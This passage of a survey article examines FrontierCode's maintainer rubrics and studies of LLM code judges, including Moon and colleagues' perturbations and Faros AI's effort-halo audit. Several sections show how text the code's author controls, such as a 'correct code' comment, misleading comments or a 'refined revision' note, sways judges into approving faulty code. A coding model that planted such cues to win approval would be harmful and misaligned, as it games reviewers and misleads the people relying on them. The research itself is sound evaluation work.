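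The scope limits are like a maintainer's request that a contributor not touch unrelated files. They can list files that a patch may or may not edit, cap the number of changed lines, or use a model to check that the edits stay inside a particular function. Small patches are easier to review, but depending on how strictly the maintainer set the limits, they could also penalise an agent for removing nearby duplicated logic.

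A sound solution can also fail fixed tests because it uses a different function name or error message. Before running the tests, Lu and colleagues therefore use a model to adjust them, or sometimes the application code, to fit the patch.

A model judge scores patches on the readability criteria and passes those that reach a set threshold. The maintainer's written instructions narrow what the judge has to decide, but it may still decide differently than the maintainer would. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the judge and the maintainer agreed on these criteria.

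Before a task enters the benchmark, its author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and submits a wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes the rubric. Devin looks for further loopholes in the rubric. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and if that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread between 0 and 100%.

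Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% reduction in grading errors, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrong solutions that pass, compared with the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it is the reduction in all misclassifications, compared with leading benchmarks generally. The figure is safer to read as a sign of better grading than as a precise error rate.

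### Two patches that print the same warning

One task shows how a maintainer can distinguish between patches that would get the same result from any ordinary test. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. It then had to use the function for every warning in the project.

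Some warnings run over several lines. With the text shortened and changed, the form that the rubric requires looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
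```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same two lines in the same place. But Opus 4.8's version relies on `LOG_WARNING` continuing to write there. Suppose the project later decides to keep its warnings in a file and changes the function accordingly:

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  log_file << "warning: ";
  return log_file;
}
```

The required version sends the whole warning to the file, but Opus 4.8's version sends only the opening line there and still shows the rest on the screen, without the sentence that explains it. A programmer would have to find and correct every multi-line warning in the project, and the compiler wouldn't flag them because the code is still valid.

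The flaw resembles the one in `price_cut`, the duplicate discount function, which also gives correct results until somebody changes the rules elsewhere. The flaw is hard to see in Opus 4.8's version because the lines are short, clear and properly formatted. But the maintainer's rubric makes the required form a blocker, so a patch with this flaw scores zero.

That severity is debatable. If the project never redirects its warnings, the two versions will be equally easy to maintain, and the patch will have been penalized for a problem that never occurs. A maintainer of jsonschema can judge better than most people how likely the project is to redirect them. Even if that is unlikely, the blocker is defensible because the task asked for all warnings to go through the new function, and in Opus 4.8's version most of a long warning doesn't.

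### Scores in three versions

A FrontierCode score is hard to interpret without its version number. Version 1.0 had 150 tasks. The Extended set included all of them, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. Each model attempted every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, and its score came from the level where it did best. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond.

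A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed the same model at 46.5% on the Main set of version 1.1. The extra 12 points must therefore come from the revised benchmark or from how Cognition ran it. The revised benchmark gives a run zero if the agent consulted an online source containing the solution, but allows other internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

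The current version dates from October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in neighbouring code that the request didn't mention.

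| Model | 2.0 | 1.1 Main | 1.0 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 46.5% | 34.3% |

These scores predate the 9 November release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They are also not the share of patches that work, because a patch that behaves perfectly can score zero, as in the `LOG_WARNING` task, and one that passes can lose points for style. Lu and colleagues did not publish a score for human contributors when they introduced the benchmark. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they saw, so a perfect score is probably not the right standard of comparison.

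### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models for them. It advertises one of these models, SWE-2, with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Several people worked on both the benchmark and the models, and Pan and colleagues write that they have been refining principles of good software engineering for evaluation and now for training. A model trained on one company's idea of good code could do well on that company's benchmark without being better by anyone else's standards. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop them leaking into training data.

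The published scores don't look like an attempt to flatter SWE-2, which was ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 but is behind both on version 2.0. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained it, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The benefit of the extra training therefore carried over to the new tasks, which suggests that SWE-2's 26-point drop wasn't caused by Cognition tuning it to the older ones. That benefit could still come partly from ideas about quality that both versions share.

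### Mergeability as a measure

Maintainers consider much that tests leave out, and they will have to work on the code later. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of maintainability than a stranger's opinion or a formula based on the number of lines, though they are still predictions about how easy the code will be to maintain.

Code that maintainers have already merged shows that such predictions can be wrong. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project originally merged. Some of the differences may exist only to fit the task, but Cognition reports that its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security hole. A rubric makes a maintainer's judgement more consistent by applying the same criteria to every patch. But if the maintainer has misjudged which changes the project will need,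 every model's patches will be graded with that same mistake.

Neither study followed the code afterwards. METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about copies of their projects, and the published FrontierCode scores cover only the finished patch. So nobody knows whether the patches that maintainers rejected for quality would have been harder to maintain than the ones they accepted. Researchers could test this with the projects' histories, which record what developers changed next. They could ask programmers to make that next change to an accepted and a rejected patch for the same issue, then time the work and count the mistakes.

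## Model judges shown the same program in different dress

FrontierCode uses a model judge for its readability criteria, and some companies use model judges to grade whole patches. Testing a model judge for bias toward tidy code is easier than testing a person. A tester can show the model a program, change only the program's appearance, and ask again in a new session, where the model has no memory of the first version. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the tester resubmits identical text, the change in appearance is responsible.

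Since 2025, several research teams have tested model judges on the same program presented in different ways. The judges often changed their verdicts, though sometimes in favour of the version that looked worse. Most of the judges also had to assess whether the code was correct, which is a different question from whether it is maintainable.

### Six edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, chose 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they took two human-written solutions, one correct and one that had produced wrong answers, and removed the comments. They then edited each of the 2,000 programs in six ways.

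| Edit | What the researchers added or changed |
|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | A comment at the top says "correct code" |
| Expert author | A comment says that an expert wrote the program |
| Novice author | A comment says that a beginner wrote it |
| Misleading comments | Two or three comments describe the program wrongly |
| Random names | Strings of 24 random letters replace the variable names |
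| Unused function | A working function from another problem, which nothing calls |

With random names, a shortened version of the discount function would look like this:

```python
def discount(qZvTnMbKsWxRdLpYhCgJfUea):
    HwXoPkDtRzLmSbYqVnJcGuFi = 0
    if qZvTnMbKsWxRdLpYhCgJfUea.member:
        HwXoPkDtRzLmSbYqVnJcGuFi += 5
    return HwXoPkDtRzLmSbYqVnJcGuFi
```

The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all old models by 2026 standards. Each judge read a task and one program, explained its reasoning, then labeled the program correct or incorrect. None of the edits changed whether the program was correct.

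### How to read a bias from two accuracy figures

If an edit makes a judge more willing to approve any program, the judge's accuracy will rise on correct programs and fall on incorrect ones. An edit that made the judge better or worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones would tend to move both accuracy figures in the same direction.

With "correct code" at the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct Python programs rose from 64.2% to 82.8%. Its accuracy on incorrect ones fell from 80.7% to 65.3%, which means that it approved 34.7% of them instead of 19.3%. Since there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, its overall approval rate rose by

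(18.6 + 15.4) / 2 = 17.0 percentage points

Its average accuracy barely changed, from 72.5% to 74.1%, so someone looking only at the average would conclude that the comment did no harm.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other edits and three more judges. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of Python programs the judge approved.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
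|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | +9.8 | +10.1 | +17.0 | +29.9 |
| Expert author | +1.1 | +2.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Novice author | −6.5 | −4.0 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Misleading comments | −21.8 | −12.0 | −10.2 | −17.0 |
| Random names | +5.2 | +8.2 | +10.3 | +1.3 |
| Unused function | −5.6 | +4.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The judges were about equally easy to sway in all five languages. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. For example, misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy more than GPT-4o-mini's.

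Few programmers would write a comment that says "correct code", and it isn't what they mean by clean code. The result is mainly a warning to anyone whose judge reads text that the code's author controls. Misleading comments matter more for maintenance. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the judge relied on a false comment about what the program did and rejected correct code because of it. The judge was wrong about correctness, because comments don't run. But a judge of maintainability could reasonably give the program a lower score, since the next programmer may believe the comment too.

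People can also misjudge code because of its comments. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether postconditions, statements of what must hold after a function runs, were correct. Comments did not improve their accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate when a comment left out part of the condition than when it matched the condition exactly. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment.

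### Random names and unused functions

Random names led to more favorable judgments in 80% of the comparisons across all judges and languages, even though they make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names for one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the Python programs. Single letters led to less favorable judgments than the original names did, but names of two or more letters led to more favorable ones, and the effect grew with length.

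Moon and colleagues suggest that the judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Random names may also simply make a program hard to follow, so that the judge misses the fault and, finding nothing wrong, approves the program. Their examples fit this second explanation better, because the judge's reasoning went wrong when the names were random, whereas with the claims of correctness and expertise the reasoning was sound but the final ruling contradicted it. People may react similarly, as the developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment did to complex code. Neither explanation easily accounts for the opposite effect of single-letter names.

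If the second explanation is right, code with random names benefited because the judges were worse at finding its faults, not because they preferred the names.

Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect. GPT-4o became less approving of Python programs, while Gemini became more approving. When Moon and colleagues added more unused functions, the effect became much stronger, though they again tested only Gemini on Python.

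| Unused functions | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Gemini approved more than half of the incorrect programs when they contained six unused functions. The extra functions also made the programs more than four times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length. Of the four judges in the earlier table, only Gemini became more approving when one function was added, so the others might not have reacted to eight in the same way.

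Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases and work through them before judging the code. This reduced the effect of random names from 8.2 to 6.6 points and the effect of the claim of correctness from 10.1 to 7.4, but average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini only reasoned about what the tests would do, and nobody ran them, which would have exposed faults regardless of what the comments said.

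### When the judge rates readability

Names and comments don't affect whether a program works, but they are a legitimate part of a readability rating. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. Each model scored each class ten times. They then made three altered versions of the classes: one with the comments removed, one with variables and methods renamed after vegetables and spices, such as "potato" and "parsley", and one with fixes for code smells reported by the static analyser SonarQube.

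The vegetable names lowered almost every score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by 20% to 78%, depending on the class. The explanations for the scores mentioned poor names 890 times, compared with four times for the original code. SonarQube registered no change, and the score from a readability classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues moved by less than 3% for ten of the 12 classes. The classifier checks whether names are dictionary words and whether the same vocabulary recurs through the code, and the vegetable names met both criteria.

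These models therefore noticed uninformative names. This is compatible with the extra approvals in Moon and colleagues' experiment, because a model can give obscure code a low readability score and still fail to find the fault in it. The names also differed, since "potato" is an obviously absurd variable name, while a string of random letters may look like a code or an abbreviation.

Removing comments mattered much less. Of the 108 average scores (nine models on 12 classes), 38 fell, nine rose and 61 stayed the same. Removing the comments from `Month`, a class in Java's standard library, shrank it from 526 lines to 177, yet only two of the nine models scored it lower. Comments mattered more to the students in Börstler and Paech's experiment. The two studies used different code, but they give no reason to think models are more impressed by comments than people are.

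After the researchers fixed the code smells, 16 of the 108 average scores rose and 14 fell. Three of the classes had no smells to fix, so their code stayed the same, but seven of their 27 scores (26%) still changed, compared with 28% for the edited classes. Fixing the smells therefore changed scores about as often as asking the models to rate the same code again.

The models reacted strongly to one surface signal, weakly to another, and not measurably to repairs that are supposed to help maintenance. Scoring the repaired code about the same may have been reasonable, given the results on code smells at Simula. Simões and Venson had no human ratings of the altered classes and no measure of how hard those classes were to change, so they could not tell which scores were right.

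*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) gives another reason to doubt model judges' quality scores. In one task, judges had to pick out high-quality code from programs that all worked. Their answers correlated only 5% to 15% with the benchmark's labels, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect agreement. Conventional rule-based metrics did better, at 25% to 33%, but that is still weak.

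### Cues in the text around the code

A judge often sees a pull request's description along with its code, and a coding agent usually writes its own description. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested the effect of such text by adding a note to the prompt and leaving the code unchanged. For each of 5,352 pairs, their judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same programming task.

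In one version, the note called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft. In another, it called the first answer extended and highly detailed and the second concise. For two of the judges, the researchers ran each pair twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second. A judge that relies on the note will do better in one order than in the other. The table below shows accuracy on code generation.

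| Judge and note about the first answer | Correct answer shown first | Correct answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, "refined" | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, "highly detailed" | 57.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "refined" | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "highly detailed" | 30.4% | 72.1% |

Both judges favoured an answer more when it was described as refined, whether or not it was correct, and less when it was described as highly detailed. The second result conflicts with the common belief that model judges favour the longest answer, although the researchers changed only the description, not the length.

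These are very small models, and the larger shifts come from the weaker one. With no note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged 52.6% over the two orders, little better than chance, so there was almost no independent judgement for the note to override. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.5% and shifted much less, but Zhao and colleagues report that their general-purpose Qwen judge gave an answer in the required form for only about 44% of inputs.

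They also tested a GPT model but don't name the version. Its accuracy on code generation rose from 80.0% to 89.2% when the note called the first answer refined. But to save money, they ran this model only with the correct answer first, so agreeing with the note was always right. The higher score doesn't show better judgement.

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) came closer to the question of maintainability. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to look for four code smells, with 175 code samples for each smell. In the leading prompts, a user said that the code was certainly clean, that it followed the SOLID principles or that a static analyser had found no problems. When the user made the claim about the analyser, the models found at most 18% of the samples that had a given smell, and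 none of those with Feature Envy.

Each leading prompt also asked the model to assign the severity "none", so the models may have been following an instruction as well as deferring to the user's opinion. The high rates at which they changed their answers are also less alarming than they look. For Feature Envy, Qwen apparently answered "none" for every sample under the leading prompts, which changed its answer for 72.6% of them. It must therefore have reported the smell in all of those samples when asked neutrally, although Fahad and colleagues say that only about 18% of their samples were smelly. The leading prompts probably made Qwen right more often.

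The remedy presented the user's statement as an unverified claim and had the models go through a checklist of evidence before deciding. The models then found between 35% and 63% of the smelly samples. The new prompt changed several things at once, so it isn't clear whether the warning or the checklist helped more.

The prompt about the analyser is realistic, since a team might well pass an analyser's results to its AI reviewer. A judge that follows those results is not an independent check, and neither were the developers who were swayed by a displayed metric in Wyrich and colleagues' experiment.

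### The effort halo

A judge unaffected by any of these cues could still prefer one model's coding style to another's. Faros AI, which compares coding models for its customers, checked its own judge for such a preference. In this judge, one model explores the project and writes a weighted checklist for the task. A second model then scores each patch against the checklist from 0 to 1, without running the patch or being told which model wrote it.

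Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes an audit of this judge on patches that had failed their tests. Seven models had attempted 217 tasks, and their failed patches received average scores from 0.68 to 0.87. Some of that spread was expected because a better model's failures are often nearly right, so the company looked only at patches that had passed none of their tests. Among these, the highest average score, 0.86, went to a model that had solved 16% of the tasks, while a model that had solved 33% scored lower.

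Faros AI calls this pattern the effort halo, meaning extra credit for failed code whose structure resembles a careful engineer's work. To find its cause, the company altered failed patches without changing how they behaved:

| Change to the failed patches | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments, or comments that repeated the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete | +0.003 |
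| The model's own comments removed | −0.006 |
| Logging, error handling and comments added to Python | −0.05 |
| Similar additions to TypeScript and JavaScript | −0.07 |
| Similar additions to Go | −0.03 |

The three changes to comments had no statistically detectable effect, including the claims of correctness that had strongly swayed Moon and colleagues' judges. Faros AI's judge marked a checklist of specific requirements, which may have left less room for a general impression than the single verdict Moon and colleagues' judges gave. Faros AI may also have used better models as judges, but it doesn't name them.

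The larger additions lowered scores, mostly on checklist items about whether the patch stayed within its task. Only about 3% of the failed patches contained any logging, too few to explain a difference found in nearly all of them. Logging had looked like the best explanation because, across the models, the amount of logging in the patches had a correlation of 0.71 with how far the judge overrated them.

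Faros AI concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure of a patch, such as how it divides the logic and which abstractions it uses. Faros AI reached this conclusion by elimination and says it did not test structure directly.

The same base model's scores also varied with its harness, the software that lets a model search and edit a project. Failed patches by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 with Agentless and 0.40 with SWE-agent. This seems to support the company's view, but a harness affects which files the model finds and how many steps it can take, so it can change how good a failed patch is as well as how it looks. Two patches that pass no tests may differ greatly in quality if one edits the right function and the other the wrong file. Faros AI found that near misses caused by mechanical slips, such as a broken import, made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures, but it did not rule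 out more general differences in quality.

The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells comparisons that depend on the judge, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Publishing a fault in its own product counts in its favour, but the conclusion that the fault is stable, hard to exploit and easy to correct for is convenient for a seller.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the same kind of judge, but it also comes from Faros AI. It reports scores for 7,291 patches from 15 systems. When one patch passed its tests and another failed on the same task, the judge scored the passing patch higher about 83% of the time, so its scores reflect more than style.

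Gerek and colleagues also found that, among patches that worked, those resembling the project's own solution scored higher, with the widest gap on criteria about which files and functions to edit. They count this as a shortcoming because the checklist was supposed to accept any correct approach. The result is harder to interpret for maintainability, since changes made where the maintainers would have made them may be easier to find and extend later, or the judge may be penalising an equally good alternative.

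Gerek and colleagues cite evidence from outside the company, a 2025 experiment in which Crupi and colleagues had models judge single functions. Even the strongest model often disagreed with the test results, and it changed some correct verdicts when the researchers rewrote the code without altering its behavior.

### Current judges and needless structure

Judges released in 2026 are much more capable than most of the judges in these experiments, and they can often run the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project and write and run their own tests.

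Across three models and three levels of reasoning effort, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). More effort helped. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any setting. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so those labels are open to dispute. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which builds a tool that has an AI reviewer check every change.

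Current reviewers therefore still err towards approval when a patch is plausible. The experiment can't show whether a tidy appearance contributes to this, because Shen and colleagues did not vary how the patches looked. They also told the reviewers not to reject a patch for its style or complexity.

No published experiment appears to have added needless layers or design patterns to a program, kept its behaviour the same, and asked a current model judge which version is easier to maintain. The two versions of the discount calculator would suit such a test.

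The closest evidence comes from Moon and colleagues' unused functions and Faros AI's added logging and error handling, and the results conflict. Those additions were fairly easy to recognise as clutter, because the unused functions never ran and the logging was unrelated to the task. A needless factory runs, and the rest of the program depends on it, so a judge has to work out its purpose before it can mark it down. Faros AI found that models whose patches contained more helper functions tended to be overrated, with a correlation of 0.32. But it never added helper functions on their own to test whether scores would rise, and the stronger correlation with logging had turned out to be misleading.

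## Model judges compared with developers

Changing a program's appearance can show that a model judge is inconsistent, but not whether it uses the same criteria as developers. Testing that requires code that both developers and models have judged.

For *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), Mittal, Shar and colleagues collected about 500 developers' choices in each of three settings. In code completion, an editor extension offered two ways to fill a gap in a file, and the developer picked one to insert. In code editing, developers highlighted code, described a change and chose between two edited versions. In chat, they asked for help on the website Chatbot Arena and chose between two replies containing code.

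### How TRACE compares preferences

The researchers' method, TRACE, has three steps. In the first, each of 13 judges chooses between the same two answers as the developer, given the same surrounding code or question. Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

The second step lists ways the answers differ. GPT-4o proposed some differences after reading a sample of the pairs. Three engineers also reviewed 30 pairs from each setting and explained their preferences. A model then merged both sets of ideas into ten rubric items for each setting, such as "Explicitness and Clarity".

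In the third step, GPT-5.1 marks every pair on every item. The mark s is 1 if answer A does better on the item, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does. The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a choice between two options from weighted factors. It has roughly this form:

log(odds of choosing A) = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

They fit the statistical model once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's choices. Every fit uses the same marks, so a difference between two coefficients for the same item suggests a difference in priorities. Suppose the coefficient for clarity were 0.8 for developers and 0.3 for a judge. If answer A were clearer than the other answer but otherwise equal, the predicted chance of choosing A would be 69% for developers and 57% for the judge.

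### How often the judges matched developers

According to the paper's summary, the best judges matched developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. These figures exclude pairs on which the judge changed its answer when the order was reversed. The table shows the best judge in each setting on that measure. The share of pairs judged consistently can be worked out from the judge's two published accuracy figures, because the lower one apparently counts inconsistent verdicts as wrong.

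| Setting | Best judge | Matched the developer, when consistent | Pairs with a consistent verdict | Other people matched the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 67.4% | 36% | 70.0% |

The best chat judge gave a consistent verdict on only about a third of the pairs. Someone who used those verdicts and flipped a coin for the rest would agree with developers about 56% of the time. Two of the three judges in the table were trained specifically for judging, but such models did not reliably beat general-purpose ones. High scores on established tests of judges, such as Skywork Critic's 93.3% on RewardBench, did not carry over either.

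The last column compares the majority view of several annotators with the original developer's choice, using only 30 pairs per setting. In editing and chat, the majority view differed from the developer's choice about a third of the time. A judge that scores below 100% in these settings is not necessarily making mistakes, because some choices depend on personal taste or on facts that only the developer knew.

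### Clarity, explanation and abstraction

In completion, five of the 13 judges gave explicitness and clarity significantly less weight than developers did. The gaps ranged from −0.50 for GPT-5 to −0.92 for Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging. Four judges, including GPT-5, gave more weight than developers did to whether the code's logic matched the intended behaviour. In editing, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity less weight than developers did, but Skywork Critic gave it more.

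The paper illustrates a clear completion with `user_count = len(users)` and an unclear one with `uc = len(u)`. Its editing example adds a comment and a better name. These are surface signals, and developers generally gave them more weight than the model judges did in both settings. This doesn't fit the idea that polished code misleads models but not developers.

The chat results fit that idea better. Four judges, again including GPT-5, gave clear and detailed explanations of the code more weight than developers did, by 0.28 to 0.36. Three gave less weight to solutions that drew on knowledge of the user's field or problem. Chat replies were typically about fifty times as long as completions, so a developer had much more to read before reaching the useful part.

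The rubric item describes how clear and detailed an explanation is, not how long it is. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's summary, which Kadam repeats, that judges prefer longer explanations while humans prefer shorter ones. A positive gap also doesn't show that developers dislike explanation, since they may like it but less than the judges do.

The three items closest to structural signals are flexibility in completion, modularity in chat, and modularity in editing. Only four of the 39 comparisons between a judge and developers on these items showed a significant gap, and in all four the judge gave structure more weight than the developers did. Skywork Critic had both gaps on modularity, while o3-mini and a small reward model (a model that scores each answer) had one each on flexibility. These results hint that some judges overvalue abstraction, but most of the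 13 judges showed no such tendency.

All of these gaps are uncertain. Comparing 13 judges on 30 items gave 390 comparisons, of which 35 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% level. The test for individual judges also treats the developers' coefficient as exact, although it is estimated from the same limited number of pairs. If the developers' coefficient for clarity is too high by chance, many judges would appear to undervalue clarity.

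GPT-5.1 decided which answer was clearer, so the coefficients depend on how it judges clarity. For completion, the researchers kept only cases where the developer had chosen the second option, since people may accept the first without looking at the other. The developers in those cases may be pickier than most.

### The stockSpan example

One pair from the study shows that clarity and function can conflict. The task was to write `stockSpan`, which takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, the consecutive days ending on that day with prices no higher than that day's. For prices of 30, 20, 25 and 40, the answers are 1, 1, 2 and 4.

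The two completions differed in how they handled the first day. The following Python sketch shows the same difference:

```python
# Version 1: the loop handles every day
def stock_span(prices):
    spans, stack = [], []
    for day in range(len(prices)):
        while stack and prices[stack[-1]] <= prices[day]:
            stack.pop()
        spans.append(day - stack[-1] if stack else day + 1)
        stack.append(day)
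    return spans

# Version 2: the first day is written out
def stock_span(prices):
    spans, stack = [1], [0]
    for day in range(1, len(prices)):
        while stack and prices[stack[-1]] <= prices[day]:
            stack.pop()
        spans.append(day - stack[-1] if stack else day + 1)
        stack.append(day)
    return spans
```

The stack holds earlier days that may still limit a later count. A reader can see at once in version 2 that the first answer is 1, but in version 1 has to work out that the stack is empty on the first day and that `day + 1` therefore gives 1. GPT-5.1 marked the second completion as clearer and the first as closer to the intended behaviour. The developer chose the second, but of the eight judges that answered consistently, five chose the first.

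The majority of the judges had a reasonable argument, because version 2 in the sketch returns `[1]` for an empty list of prices instead of an empty list. The line in the original completion that sets the first answer to 1 would also fail on an empty array. But if the developer's program never passes an empty list, the clearer version may still have been the better choice.

Suppose someone later wants to count only the earlier days, not the current one. In version 1, the programmer edits the line that calculates the count. In version 2, the programmer also has to change the `[1]` at the top to `[0]`, and missing it would make only the first answer wrong. Version 2, which the developer found clearer, is therefore slightly riskier to change in this way. Nobody had asked the developer to choose the more maintainable version, and the judges' instructions mentioned relevance, accuracy and style.

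### Where the figures 0.25 and 0.02 come from

Other studies ask both models and people to rate code. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared model ratings with human ones on CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 snippets from three older collections of human ratings. The correlation was 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and zero in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Kadam cites the Java and Python figures as evidence that model judges are weak on readability. The readability classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues did slightly better than the models in Java, at 0.31.

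The two figures combine results from ten models. Six had only about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the other four included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old. The prompts were general and asked for a score from 0 to 20. The figures are a fair summary of that experiment, but not of what model judges can do in general.

The models were also more lenient than people, rating 65.0% of the snippets as readable, compared with 43.7% for people, who more often gave neutral ratings. Leniency alone would not lower a correlation, because adding two points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But leniency would matter to a team that accepts any code scoring above a fixed threshold.

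Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up 82% of the aspects the models mentioned when explaining their scores. Ouédraogo and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on superficial features. But the prompts listed those four aspects, along with complexity and clarity, as things to consider, so the explanations partly repeat the instructions.

A second set of prompts supports this reading by listing criteria that developers had endorsed in earlier research, such as shallow nesting and a clear purpose. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, but the average error of the scores barely changed, from 0.98 to 1.00 on a five-point scale. For Java test code, the error fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.83. A judge's explanations can therefore change a lot without its scores moving much closer to people's.

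### Newer models and the same ratings

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol one of CoReEval's prompts and compared its scores with human ratings in six data sets. The table shows rank correlations for GPT-6.1 Sol and for a much older formula by Posnett and colleagues, which uses only Halstead volume, the number of lines and a measure of how varied the code's symbols are.

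| Data set | What people rated | GPT-6.1 Sol | Posnett formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 Java programs | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Buse | 100 short Java snippets | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Scalabrino | 200 Java methods | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Schnappinger | 304 Java classes | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| JetBrains | 119 Java snippets | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 |

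CoReEval drew on the Buse, Dorn and Scalabrino collections. On two of these, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people far more than the CoReEval figures suggest. On average, however, it did only about as well as a formula with three inputs. Wang and Barr's predictor averaged 0.63, though they had chosen its features using all six data sets.

The Buse collection is the exception. Noisy human ratings can hold down a correlation, and *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* reports that up to a third of the evaluations in readability data sets contradict themselves. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) likewise found that people did not consistently agree about readability. But noise can't explain the result for Buse, where 121 people rated each snippet. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the highest correlation that even a perfect judge can expect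 with the average of n people is

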